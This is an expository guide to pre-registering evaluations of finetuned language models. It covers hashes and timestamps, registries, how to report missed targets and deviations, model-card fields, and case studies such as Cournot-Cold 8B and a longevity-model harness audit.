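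A finetuning team can make a forecast in much the same way, although none of these forecasts concerned finetuning. It could train the coding model on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, measure how much each doubling raises the score on the development set, and forecast the gain from 4,000. Before registering the forecast, it should check how well it could have predicted the 2,000-example result from the two smaller runs.

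## How can an outsider check that the plan came first?

A plan published alongside the results looks the same whether the team wrote it before or after seeing them. Outsiders need evidence that the plan was frozen before the results and has not changed since. Several tools provide this evidence, but none can rule out that someone had already run the evaluation in private.

### Hashes and timestamps

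Once the medical coding team has finished its plan, it can run the file through SHA-256, a standard function that produces a 64-character code called a hash. Anyone who has the file can compute the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different file that matches it. The team can also hash its questions, settings and scoring code, list all the hashes in one file (a manifest), and hash the manifest, so that a single hash covers everything.

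A matching hash shows that the reader has the file the team hashed, but not when the team hashed it, so the team has to give the hash to an outside party that will date it. Panossian sealed the plan for a study of theory formats and timestamped it using a service that follows the RFC 3161 standard and OpenTimestamps, which anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. Both sets of timestamps predate the random assignment of formats. Any correction to the sealed file would break the match, so Panossian reproduces it unchanged and leaves in three statements that are no longer true, including the statement that the study contains no results.

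The team should publish the whole hash. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives only the beginning of each frozen protocol's hash, in some cases eight characters. There are about 4.3 billion possible eight-character beginnings, so someone with an ordinary computer could rewrite a plan and vary its spacing until the new hash began the same way, probably within hours. There is no sign that the researchers did this, but publishing all 64 characters would have ruled it out.

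### Commits and tags

Most AI teams keep their files in git. Each commit includes a date and the hash of the commit before it, so altering an old plan changes the hash of every later commit. Anyone who copied the repository earlier would notice. But if the repository has been private, the team can rebuild its history with any dates it likes, because git takes the date from the user's computer. The team can also move a tag, which is only a name for a commit. The team should therefore upload the commit at the freeze to a public site that keeps its own record of the upload and lets other people copy the commit.

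*LuthorSQL* (2026), which describes a model that turns questions into database queries, acknowledges this weakness. Its registrations were private files, and the researchers say that the commit times are their own records. They committed the plan for a memorization test at 00:12 and its first result at 00:19. They first committed two other registrations together with the results, so no commit date shows that those plans came first. They intend to use an outside registry in future.

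Run logs can make a false history harder to fake. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the logs record which version of the code produced them, so a forger would have to fabricate runs lasting hours and using millions of tokens. However, a team could run the evaluation, read the results, write a plan to suit them and then run everything again, producing genuine logs that are dated after the plan. The researchers in the 2026 study also drafted one of their plans while its run was under way, although they say nobody had read any of the output.

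### Registries, embargoes and secret questions

A registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted stores the plan on its own servers and dates it, so the researchers cannot backdate it. But the registry cannot verify their claim that no data exist yet.

A team can keep its plan from rivals for a time by registering it under an embargo. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of software that looks for unusual graphs, registered only the hashes of its files. It made four registrations between 13 and 16 October 2026, under an embargo that lasted until the first version of the paper appeared. Readers can now hash the released plan and compare the result with the hash in the first registration. OSF's date shows that the plan and its first 22 amendments existed by 18:54 UTC on 13 October. The claim that nobody had yet looked at certain combined results rests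 on the researchers' own records, as does the timing of their later follow-up work.

The coding team can keep its test questions secret in the same way. It registers only the hash of the question file, then publishes the file or shows it to an auditor after scoring. If a file contains only something short, such as a single forecast figure, an outsider could discover it by hashing every plausible figure until one matched. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

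A hash is of little use to the public if the hashed file is never released. *What Does a Harness Repair?* will not release its question texts or model outputs, though it keeps a manifest of hashes for each run. Readers can check the plan against its published hash, but only someone with access to the withheld files could check them against the manifest.

A team could also timestamp ten plans with different targets and reveal only the one that worked. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions and OSF makes registrations public after the embargo. A private collection of timestamped hashes has neither safeguard. It is reassuring when a team also lists its unsuccessful plans. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* does this, and includes a plan the researchers never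 carried out.

### A locked file for each world

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out the laws of three worlds from plain descriptions of events. In the hardest world, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. Zhang locked each world's plan file, including the prompts and judging scripts, before collecting that world's main data.

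The lock consists of a git tag and a SHA-256 hash in the file's header. Software recomputes the hash at every commit and rejects the commit if the result doesn't match the header. Someone could edit the file and update the hash too, but both edits would show up in the project's history. Zhang tells readers to hash the file and compare the result with the header. The calculation must leave out the header's hash, because adding it changes the file's hash, so readers need to know exactly which part of the file to hash.

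After every call, the program that runs the test compares the model name in the reply with the version fixed beforehand, and stops if they differ. This catches a version change only if the provider labels the new version correctly.

Nobody may edit a locked file, so Zhang puts any later correction in a new file with its own tag and hash, and results obtained under the new file must mention the deviation. The original file remains the reference for the experiments run under it. Two of the worlds have two locked rounds. In both, the second round's prompt also asked for the smallest possible set of rules, with cross-references between them, and the pass rate rose. Readers can see from the tags that the headline results for these worlds, 6 passes in 15 attempts each, come from the second prompt. In the decaying world, which had one round, the models passed 0 of 15.

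Zhang calls pre-registration "a floor and not a ceiling", because locked criteria don't stop a judge from misapplying them. In the decaying world, one judge checking for banned words repeatedly reported words that were not in the answer or not on the list. Zhang found these errors only because a second judge disagreed often enough to trigger a human audit.

### A record or a gate

In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) tested five ideas from the physics of solids for compressing language models. An autonomous AI agent did most of the work under Lu's direction. For each idea that reached an experiment, the agent committed a plan to a public git repository before collecting pilot data. Each plan listed the hypothesis, the models, the baselines, the predicted numbers and the conditions for abandoning the idea. To pass, an effect had to exceed the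 noise by at least three standard deviations across at least three random seeds.

Lu abandoned all five ideas. Lu dropped one during the literature search because other researchers had already published equivalent methods, and experiments clearly refuted three more. One plan predicted that attention, the weight a model gives to earlier text, would fall off exponentially with distance in 65% to 85% of GPT-2-medium's attention heads, but an exponential curve fitted best in only 2 of the 384 heads. Another plan predicted that a model's table of word representations could shrink at least eightfold, but at the required accuracy the method made GPT-2's table 1.55 times larger.

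The remaining idea failed its main test but passed a registered cross-check, with a correlation of 0.523 against a required 0.40. Lu later found that filler made up an average of 84% of the text positions in one of the measurements. Without the filler, the correlation was 0.047. The plan did come first, but that did not prevent a mistake in the data.

Lu had also designed a program to stop a paper from being built or uploaded if no plan predated its experiment. Earlier versions of the paper said that the program guarded the agent's paper-writing commands, but the code never did this. In September 2026, Lu found that the program was not connected to the agent's software and found no evidence that it had ever run. Connecting it might have made things worse by giving false confidence, because the part meant to detect numerical claims found none in Lu's manuscript and treated the "50K" in "50K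 tokens" as a temperature.

Lu concludes that the git timestamp is "a record, not a gate". The timestamp leaves evidence if a team breaks a rule, but it doesn't stop the team from breaking it, as a gate would. Zhang's check of the model name is a gate, and the git tag is a record. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a gate was working unless it logs each run, which Lu's did not. A team that relies on a gate should test it by breaking the rule on purpose, for example by editing a frozen plan and trying to commit it.

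Lu's record still depends on nobody having rewritten the repository's history. For readers who don't trust the team, Lu suggests signed commits or OpenTimestamps. A signature shows who made a commit, but the signer supplies the date, so OpenTimestamps is the better evidence of timing.

### Registering before the model exists

A genuine timestamp doesn't show that a plan came before any testing if the model was already available, because the team could have tried many plans on it in private and registered the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by registering their plan first and then testing it on the next model released.

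The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 11 configurations that varied the wording, hints, worked examples, sampling settings and number of items per prompt. In the first task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Chatbots were not yet widely available, so the researchers treated every "AI" label as an error. They counted a configuration as hacked if it gave that label to at least 3% of the reviews. In the second task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The later day was lower in about half the pairs, so a configuration counted as hacked if it chose that day at least 53% of the time.

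Their AsPredicted plan is dated 25 March 2026, after the pilot on 14 earlier models. It allowed mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available through OpenRouter, but not small or specialized versions. The confirmatory model, Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March, six days after the plan. Across the two tasks, 6 of the 7 configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed to hack Grok 4.20.

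The registration did not list GPT 5.4 among the earlier models. The researchers added it for completeness and say that this does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but all seven cases come from it. The result holds without it. GPT 5.3 Chat, the next most recent model, had five hacked cases in the published tables, and none carried over to Grok 4.20.

Pooling all the models, before and after registration, gives larger numbers:

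| Task | Hacked cases | Not hacked on the next model | Hacked share of all usable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the published tables, helps to explain the others. In the diary task, a hacked configuration also hacked the next model 27% of the time, only slightly more than the 24% for all results. Many of these hacks were probably luck, since 100 tosses of a fair coin give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. The protocol helps here mainly because the researcher gets one attempt instead of eleven. In the review task, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of the bias carried over to the next model.

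Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not have been enough, because at least one configuration hacked four of the six models released after 25 March. Even if a researcher deliberately registered the most promising configuration, the protocol blocked at least 60% of hacks. With models from only one provider, it blocked at least 50%, though some providers had very few models. The researchers also planted real differences in the diary data, and tests on the next model confirmed them about as often as repeat tests on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

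### Using this for a finetuned model

The protocol works because the researchers had no control over Grok 4.20. A finetuning team makes its own model, and outsiders cannot count its training runs, so the team could register a plan, train five versions, score them all and present the best as the first model trained after registration.

The protocol is better suited to a claim about the team's training method. The team can register its data, settings, checkpoint rule and number of runs, then apply them to the first eligible base model that another developer releases. The team has to pay for more training, and a failure would be hard to interpret because the settings may not suit the new base model. Outsiders would still have to trust the team to report every run.

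A team could also use the protocol to choose a judge. It saves the answers of the original and finetuned models, registers the grading instructions, and has the first eligible judge released afterwards grade both sets. The team can't have adjusted the instructions to suit that judge. The plan should require the judge's grades to agree with a set of human labels before they count, because the team can't have validated the judge in advance either.

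None of this helps with a claim about a particular finetuned model that already exists, because a different model's result is not evidence of that model's score. To test such a claim, the team needs to register its plan and a hash of the model's weights, and then have someone outside the team write new questions.

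## How is a missed target reported?

A dated plan shows readers which targets a team set, and the team then has to report the outcome of each one. A target can go unmet in four ways, and only one of them means that the model wasn't good enough.

### Four kinds of shortfall

| What happened | How the team can tell | What it may write |
|---|---|---|
| The model fell short | The run was valid, and the whole interval lies on the wrong side of the threshold | The model did not reach the target, and by how much |
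| The data could not decide | The run was valid, and the interval lies on both sides of the threshold | The evaluation did not show that the model reached the target, with the interval |
| The run was invalid | The team loaded the wrong checkpoint, for example, or the server cut off half the answers | What broke, and nothing about the model |
| The measuring instrument failed | The run went to plan, but the judge or the question set failed a check of its own | What the check found, and nothing about the model on this target |

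A target counts as missed if a valid evaluation did not show that the model met it, either because the model fell short or because the data were inconclusive. If the run was invalid or the instrument failed, the target remains untested.

Lu could report that several ideas for compressing language models had failed, but Zhu and Zhang could draw no conclusion about their main question because their judge failed its consistency checks.

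The team's next step also differs. If the result was inconclusive, more questions will help, but the team can't keep adding them until the interval clears the threshold. A model whose true gain is exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test. If the team checks after each of five equal batches of questions and stops as soon as the model passes, that chance rises to about 7%. The team should instead register a second test on a new, fixed-size set of questions. If the run was invalid, the team can fix the fault and run the evaluation again. If the judge failed, rerunning the evaluation won't help, and the team needs a new judge and a new plan.

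The team should decide whether the run was valid before it opens the scores, as Panossian's plan required.

### A results table

Here is how the medical coding team might report four registered targets. The model and all the numbers are invented. As before, a target is met only if the whole 95% interval satisfies the threshold.

| Registered target | Threshold | Result | 95% interval | Verdict | Deviation |
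|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 800 held-out coding questions, compared with the baseline | at least 5 points higher | 10.0 points higher | 6.8 to 13.2 higher | met | D1 |
| Share of those 800 replies containing a code that does not exist | at most 2% | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.5% | met | none |
| Accuracy on 2,600 general medical questions, compared with the baseline | at most 2 points lower | 5.0 points lower | 3.6 to 6.4 lower | missed: fell short | none |
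| Share of 400 justifications that the judge accepts, compared with the baseline | at least 5 points higher | 8.0 points higher | 2.9 to 13.1 higher | missed: undecided | D2 |

The table has a row for every registered target, in the same order as the plan. D1 and D2 refer to entries in the team's log of deviations.

Many people will read only the abstract, so the misses belong there too:

> The finetuned model met two of four registered targets. Its accuracy on held-out coding questions rose by 10.0 points (target: at least 5), and 0.6% of its replies contained a non-existent code (target: at most 2%). However, its accuracy on general medical questions fell by 5.0 points (target: a loss of at most 2), and we could not establish whether the judge's acceptance rate for its justifications rose by the required 5 points.

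A more typical abstract would say that the model "improves coding accuracy by 10 points while largely preserving general medical knowledge". This doesn't state the size of the loss, which is only implied by the word "largely".

### Ways to hide a miss

The team could hide the loss of medical knowledge without reporting any false numbers. The simplest way is to omit that target and report only the other three. The team could also change the measure, for example by reporting how helpful a judge found the answers instead of how many were correct, and still call the row "general medical knowledge". Or it could loosen the threshold and write that the loss "stayed within 7 points", which is true because the whole interval lies within that limit.

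A team that misses its target can often find a subgroup with a better result and emphasize that instead. Suppose the 2,600 questions cover twenty specialties equally and the model truly lost 5 points in every one. With only 130 questions per specialty, random variation gives about a 75% chance that at least one specialty shows no loss. If that specialty is cardiology, the team could write that the model "retains its knowledge of cardiology".

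A reader can catch all of these by comparing the report with the plan line by line, but few do. In medicine, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for every clinical trial that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They checked the outcomes in each report against those the investigators had specified before the trial began, using the trial's protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, its registry entry. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check.

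| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes that the report gave correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes that the report gave correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| Unplanned outcomes that the report presented without saying they were new | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials with discrepancies that called for a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Correction letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

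These figures count only undisclosed changes. The project used the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials, which let investigators change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted a declared change as correct reporting. They also disclosed that they had added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to print all the planned outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes they printed. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date. This objection has some merit, because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial. For the others, some of the discrepancies may reflect careless registration rather than a change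 of outcome.

The count of new outcomes also depends on a strict rule that counts each measurement time as a separate outcome. One trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years contributed 21 of the 365 new outcomes. The project did not assess whether the changes made treatments look better. An earlier review that the researchers cite found eight studies of this question, and in half of the trials the switching favoured statistically significant results.

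### The deviation log

A team that changes something after the freeze should record the change in a deviation log when it happens. Each entry should give the date and time, what the plan required, what the team did instead, the reason, which targets the change affects, and what anyone on the team had seen by then. If possible, the team should also report the result with and without the change.

Suppose the code that reads the answers recognizes a diagnosis code only if it includes the decimal point, as in E11.9. The model sometimes writes E119, which means the same thing, and the team decides to accept both. It could have made this change at two different times:

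| Field | Change on 4 May | Change on 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Accept only E11.9 | Accept only E11.9 |
| What the team did | Accepted E119 as well, for both models | Accepted E119 as well, for both models |
| Reason | Both forms name the same diagnosis | Both forms name the same diagnosis |
| Targets affected | Coding accuracy | Coding accuracy |
| What the team had seen by then | Answers to development questions | Both models' held-out scores, and 24 finetuned and 3 original answers without the point |

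The change is the same in both columns, as is the reason, which is a good one. But on 12 May, the team could see that the change might add as much as 3 points to its gain. If the original model had left out the decimal point instead, the team might never have looked for the problem. The last field matters most because only it shows whether the scores could have influenced the decision. After the later change, the team should base its verdict on the frozen code and report the other score beside it.

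D1 in the results table is the earlier version. D2 records that the judge failed to return a verdict on 14 justifications and that the team sent them again. By then the team had seen the judge's verdicts on the original model but none on the finetuned one. Leaving out all 14 would give a gain of 7.5 points and the same overall verdict.

Results must count as "seen" even if the team has looked only at a few raw answers, the number of failed calls, or a partial average on a progress screen, because it learns something from any of these. Hu and Tang usefully disclosed how many runs had finished before they wrote their analysis script.

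Some of the medical investigators missed this point. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters, and Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies in a companion paper. One team, which had compared drugs for resistant hypertension, said it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. If so, it could not have chosen them by looking at which drug did better. That makes a late change much less worrying, but readers can take it into account only if the trial report discloses the change and when it happened. Other teams replied that they had not intended to manipulate their findings, but people can favour a convenient choice without intending to, so a log is more useful than such an assurance.

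### Cournot-Cold 8B

A model card is the page that documents a published model. *Cournot-Cold 8B*, an August 2026 card from Laplace Research, describes a model that forecasts events. Laplace Research finetuned it from Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 81,870 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The model takes a question and its dates, without any news or market prices, and returns the probability that the answer will be yes.

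The card's headline result is a Brier score of 0.1893. This is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

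A forecaster can also do fairly well by giving the same answer every time. If a share r of the events happen, always forecasting r gives a score of r × (1 − r). About half of the headline questions ended in yes, so the best constant forecast scores 0.2500. The model's score is 24% lower. On the 3,000 development questions, the model's score of 0.1674 was 30% lower than the best constant forecast's.

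Laplace Research committed in advance, in a public git history, to a freeze date of 15 August 2026. The headline score comes from 277 Manifold questions that resolved after that date, so at the freeze the team could not have known the final outcomes and the training data could not have contained them. But the card gives no target score, so readers cannot tell whether the model met or missed one.

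#### A leak in the evaluation set

On 27 August, before releasing the model, Laplace Research found a defect in its evaluation. Each prompt was supposed to include the date the question was scheduled to close, but for all 132 questions then in the set, it gave the date the question had resolved. That date could reveal the answer. For example, if a question asks whether a minister will resign by December and the prompt gives an August date, the minister has probably resigned.

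Under the classification above, the measuring instrument had failed, and the old headline score of 0.1800 could not support a claim about the model. Laplace Research corrected the prompts, enlarged the set to 277 questions, and published the new score of 0.1893 with an account of the error.

Laplace Research also tried to measure how much the leak had helped. On the original 132 questions, correcting the date raised the Brier score by 0.0070, but the interval, from −0.0155 to +0.0330, was too wide to show whether the leak had helped at all. Laplace Research estimates that it would need about 1,584 questions to detect an effect of that size. It nevertheless attributes most of the change in the headline score to the new questions. Its own estimate suggests that the date correction caused most of the change, since 0.0070 is about three quarters of the total rise of 0.0093, but the interval is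 too wide to support either conclusion.

The error had gone unnoticed because there was no script to rebuild the question file, so nobody could check how its contents were produced. Hashing the file when it was frozen would not have revealed the error. The new script rejects any question without a scheduled closing date.

#### The 117 questions from another market

Laplace Research also tested the model on questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet real money. After the freeze, 117 of these questions resolved, 27 of them to yes. The model scored 0.2064, and a constant forecast of 23% scored 0.1775. The difference was 0.0289, with an interval from −0.0109 to +0.0673. Laplace Research wrote that the model was statistically indistinguishable from the constant, which is the right wording for an undecided result.

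The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model, because nobody could have known before the questions resolved that 23% was the best constant forecast. But it shows why a Brier score needs a baseline. The model's scores on Manifold (0.1893) and Kalshi (0.2064) are similar, but the Manifold score is well below that of the constant forecast for its questions, while the Kalshi score is above it.

Laplace Research's *Cournot-Cold 1.7B* reports the same test for a smaller model, which scored 0.0362 worse than the constant, with an interval from +0.0004 to +0.0720. The smaller model therefore fell short, while the result for the larger one was undecided. Yet there was no clear difference between the two models in a direct comparison. When the group trained the smaller model twice with identical settings, the two versions differed significantly on the development questions. The published intervals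 don't include this variation between training runs, so a lower bound of 0.0004 is weak evidence that a model trained this way does worse than the constant.

On 30 August, Laplace Research rebuilt its Kalshi question set because it had no code that could reproduce the old one. Its *Tarot-Draw 8B*, the card for the same model under a new name, withdraws the section on the 117 questions and calls the old framing wrong "in the direction that made us look careful". Three quarters of the 117 questions had been about elections, many of them obscure local races, which the model forecasts badly.

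Laplace Research's *Tarot-Draw 1.7B* reports that the result reversed with the new mix of questions. On 183 post-freeze questions from the rebuilt set, the smaller model scored 0.1577, significantly better than the constant's 0.2496. Nearly half of those questions were about entertainment. Laplace Research attributes the reversal to the change in subjects and warns readers not to treat either result as evidence about contamination. A plan that fixed the share of questions from each subject would have prevented the reversal.

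The renamed card for the larger model also argues that contamination doesn't explain the model's poor results on elections, because the model did no worse on election questions that resolved after the freeze. By the card's own figures, the model did slightly worse on them, scoring 5.8% above the constant after the freeze and 3.3% above it before. With only 69 election questions after the freeze, the difference could easily be chance, but the comparison can't rule out contamination.

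Laplace Research had a good reason to rebuild the set, but did so after publishing an unflattering result. It discloses the change on the renamed card but leaves out most of the old Kalshi scores, including those for the 117 questions, so a reader who sees only that card cannot compare the old scores with the new ones. The card's list of weaknesses still includes the old result for 461 election questions, although the new set has only 382.

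All these figures are self-reported. Laplace Research says its work includes pre-registration and publishing results that don't work, and its page shows a single account behind its recent updates. Outsiders can recompute the scores from the published forecasts with a script that needs no model. But the group's decision log, which records failed experiments and abandoned claims, is private. Laplace Research says nothing on the card depends on the log. That may be true of the arithmetic, but without the log outsiders can't see how many things the group tried or what it had seen when it made each change.

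### Where targets fit on a model card

Most teams that release a finetuned model publish a card on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The evaluation section of Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has fields for the testing data, the factors that might affect the model's behaviour, the metrics, the results and a summary. The template advises developers to choose "target fairness metrics" based on which errors would do the most harm. It has no field for a threshold set in advance, a verdict on whether the model met it, or a deviation from the plan.

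The site also has a structured format for scores, described in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. Developers have to enter the dataset, task and score, and can add a date, source and note. The format has no field for an interval or a threshold. A "verified" badge shows that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, but not that anyone had set a target beforehand.

Newer proposals put little more emphasis on targets than earlier ones. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short evaluation summary, designed after a review of 68 papers about problems in reporting. The summary's main table lists each ability with its benchmark, metric and scores, but has no column for the developer's target. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) includes a field for a link to a pre-registration, but that field was empty in the records compiled for all 635 benchmarks.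 The records came from existing sources, so they could have missed plans that those sources did not link to.

For now, a team has to fit its targets into the existing sections of a model card. On the standard Hugging Face card, it can put the table of targets under "Results" and link to the plan and the deviation log under "More Information". The template describes "Summary" as a short version for general readers, so the sentence covering all four targets belongs there.

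## What did pre-registered studies of finetuned models find?

In three papers from 2026, researchers pre-registered tests of finetuned models, or of the harness around one, and reported results that went against their predictions. They fixed their plans at different stages.

| Study | What the researchers trained | When they fixed the plan |
|---|---|---|
| *What Does a Harness Repair?* | Nothing, because others had already finetuned the model | Before scoring |
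| *Form, Not Content?* | Two small add-ons to a code-writing model | Before scoring, and apparently before training |
| *Answering in the User's Variety* | Versions of two chat models | Before any result, for the five targets of its new training method |

### The longevity model's rescue

Bowen Xu and Boyu Chen began *What Does a Harness Repair?* after one of their earlier results did not hold up. They had run an automatic search for a better harness for a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had finetuned on data about ageing. In the starting setup, the model could "think", or write out its reasoning before answering, but had only 64 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. The search found a fix they called a rescue, in which the harness reran the question with thinking switched off if the model had used nearly all its tokens. The rescue produced many more readable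 answers, and did so again on a second batch of questions.

Then Xu and Chen discovered that their software had been sending the model the correct answer to each question, formatted as something the model had already said. Repeating the experiment had not exposed the leak, because every repetition contained it. They found it by comparing the server's token count for each prompt with their own. The counts differed by the length of the leaked answer.

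They repaired the software, registered a new test and ran it once on 556 questions that no earlier experiment had used. The starting setup gave no readable answer to any of them, so almost any setup that let the model finish a sentence would have looked like a large improvement. Switching thinking off was about as accurate as the rescue (1.2 points higher, with an interval from 2.8 lower to 5.2 higher) and used less than half as many tokens.

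They also compared the setups with a constant-answer baseline, which always gives the same answer. On a task that asked for a person's age band, always answering "30 to 45" was right 49.3% of the time, and the setups scored between 47.1% and 49.3%.

### Sixty-five registered results

Xu and Chen then registered four studies to find out how common such problems are. They froze each plan before running any model on that study's replication and test questions. They trained no weights, so the plans could not guard against choices made during finetuning. The paper reports all 65 main results from the first two studies.

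One question was how much of a harness's gain comes from answers becoming readable. When a team switches from an old setup to a new one, the gain divides exactly into three parts:

gain = V + B + L

V is the gain on questions that only the new setup answers readably, B is the change on questions that both setups answer readably, and L is the loss on questions that only the old setup answers readably. For SmolLM3-3B, a small general model, on school mathematics problems, switching from 512 tokens for thinking and answer to no thinking gave V = 19.7 points, B = −3.6 and L = −5.3. Together, these raised the score by 10.8 points, although the model did worse on questions it had already answered readably.

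Xu and Chen decided in advance to call a gain mainly a matter of readability if V supplied more than 80% of V + B. Seven of the 12 combinations of model and test met this threshold. In the other five, switching thinking off brought no clear gain, and in two of them it lowered the score by 24 and 29 points. The finetuned longevity model showed no clear gain because 512 tokens were enough for nearly all of its answers.

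They also predicted that switching thinking off would never score 5 or more points below a rescue. In the first study this held in 7 of 9 combinations, but failed on the mathematics problems by 8.9 points for SmolLM3-3B and 34.2 points for Intern-S1-mini. So the finding that had undermined the original rescue did not generalize to problems where reasoning helps.

### Faults planted on purpose

A replication had not exposed the leak, so Xu and Chen added six known faults to their own pipeline, one at a time. They checked whether each fault distorted the score in the same way on two separate sets of questions, in which case a team that repeated its experiment would have confirmed a false score. They counted a distortion as reproduced if it exceeded 5 points in the same direction on both sets and differed by less than 5 points between them.

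| Planted fault | Models tested | Distortion reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The starting setup has too few tokens to answer | 4 | 4 |
| The scorer counts unreadable answers as "A" | 3 | 3 |
| A fallback rule fills in wrong entries in the answer key | 4 | 2 |
| The software sends the model the correct answer | 4 | 0 |
| The questions are unevenly divided between the sets | 4 | 0 |
| The software loads the wrong output layer | 1 | 0 |

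The total is 9 of 20, but the first two rows were close to certain. If the scorer counts every unreadable answer as "A", the error equals the share of unreadable answers for which "A" is correct, and that share will be similar in any two large samples. The faulty answer key is more informative. It lowered the longevity model's score by 14.5 points in one set, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 9.7 points in one set and 9.0 in the other.

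The leaked answer that started the investigation did not meet the criterion for any of the four models. This doesn't mean that replication would have exposed the leak, and a replication in the original search had missed it. A fault also fails the criterion if its effect is small or differs between the two sets, and several verdicts were inconclusive because the intervals were too wide.

The comparison of token counts was useful again. It flagged none of seven clean pipelines, whereas one of the other checks flagged all seven and so could not distinguish faulty pipelines from sound ones.

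### Thirty-four points above the wrong baseline

In the second study, Xu and Chen used GEPA, the prompt-improving tool that Hu and Tang also tested, to search for a harness around Qwen3-14B, a larger general model. The questions, from a longevity benchmark, were about a person's age band, which of two people was older, and whether someone survived for ten years.

| Setup | Share correct |
|---|---|
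| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-14B, first harness from GEPA | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-14B, second harness from GEPA | 0.545 |
| The best constant answer | 0.539 |
| The finetuned 1.7B model, thinking off | 0.631 |

In the registered comparison, between each harness and the same model with thinking off, the gain was 34 points. Over a baseline that always gives the same answer, the gains were 0.1 and 0.6 points, and both intervals included zero. An advantage of up to 2 points over that baseline remains possible.

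On the survival questions, "Yes" was correct 84% of the time. With thinking off and no special prompt, the model said "Yes" in 16% of its readable answers. With the two harnesses it said "Yes" in 95% and 98% of them, and its accuracy was 84.7% and 83.7%. On these questions, the harnesses that the search produced were in effect long instructions to say "Yes". Overall, the harnesses tied with a constant answer, but they did better at judging which person was older and worse at guessing age bands.

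The second study's plan did not include the comparison with a constant answer as a test. Xu and Chen computed it after they had the outputs. If they had reported only what they registered, they would have reported a 34-point gain that met every requirement in their plan.

In the third study, Xu and Chen made the comparison a registered test and chose the constant answer from the search questions instead of the test questions, so that it had no unfair advantage. When the task was to judge the sentiment of sentences from financial news, all four harnesses beat the constant answer by 14 to 20 points and also beat the model with thinking off. A harness search can therefore produce a real improvement. The results on a set of forecasting questions were much more like the earlier case. All four harnesses scored within a point of always saying "no", and said "no" in at least 93% of their readable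 answers. The plan required 1,000 test questions and this set had 977, so Xu and Chen had classed it as exploratory before running a model on it, and they gave it no verdict.

### What the longevity training cost

The second study also compared the longevity model with the model its developers had started from, using the same questions and settings with thinking off:

| Test | Before finetuning | After finetuning | Change |
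|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity questions | 21.7% | 63.1% | +41.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 38.4% | 22.0% | −16.4 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.0% | 6.6% | −63.4 points |

The model lost almost all of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Unreadable answers probably don't explain the loss, since 99% of its answers to these problems were readable in a similar setting. If the developers had registered a no-worse-than target for general abilities, they would have missed it by a wide margin.

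Xu and Chen had decided in advance to treat this comparison as descriptive and had listed the conclusions they would not draw from it. The finetuning data included the same types of question from other years of the same health survey, so the 41-point gain may reflect practice with the format as much as knowledge of ageing.

### A missing list of hashes

In the fourth study, Xu and Chen asked whether lopsided search questions push a harness towards the more common answer. They ran 60 searches with two small models, some on question sets with equal numbers of each answer and some on sets with an 80:20 split. They then measured the finished harness's accuracy on questions with the less common answer. On true-or-false claims, this accuracy was lower with the 80:20 split, falling from 74.9% to 57.6% for one model and from 83.4% to 68.5% for the other. On questions from a prediction market, it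 fell from 19.2% to 0.9% and from 13.6% to 1.9%. The registered interval excluded zero in three of these four cases.

Xu and Chen nevertheless draw no confirmatory conclusion from any of this. They had planned to hash the exact text of every request and commit the lists of hashes before the first replication call. Their software instead built each request just before sending it and saved the hash then. They noted the difference before the replication stage, but as a change that affected nothing, not as a deviation.

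After the researchers had read all the results, a review by the AI coding tool Codex pointed out that their own rules counted any departure from a registered procedure as a deviation, and that a single deviation made every claim in the study descriptive. They accepted this, logged the deviation as D001 and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers in the report stayed the same, but the five of twelve claims that had met their criteria became descriptive.

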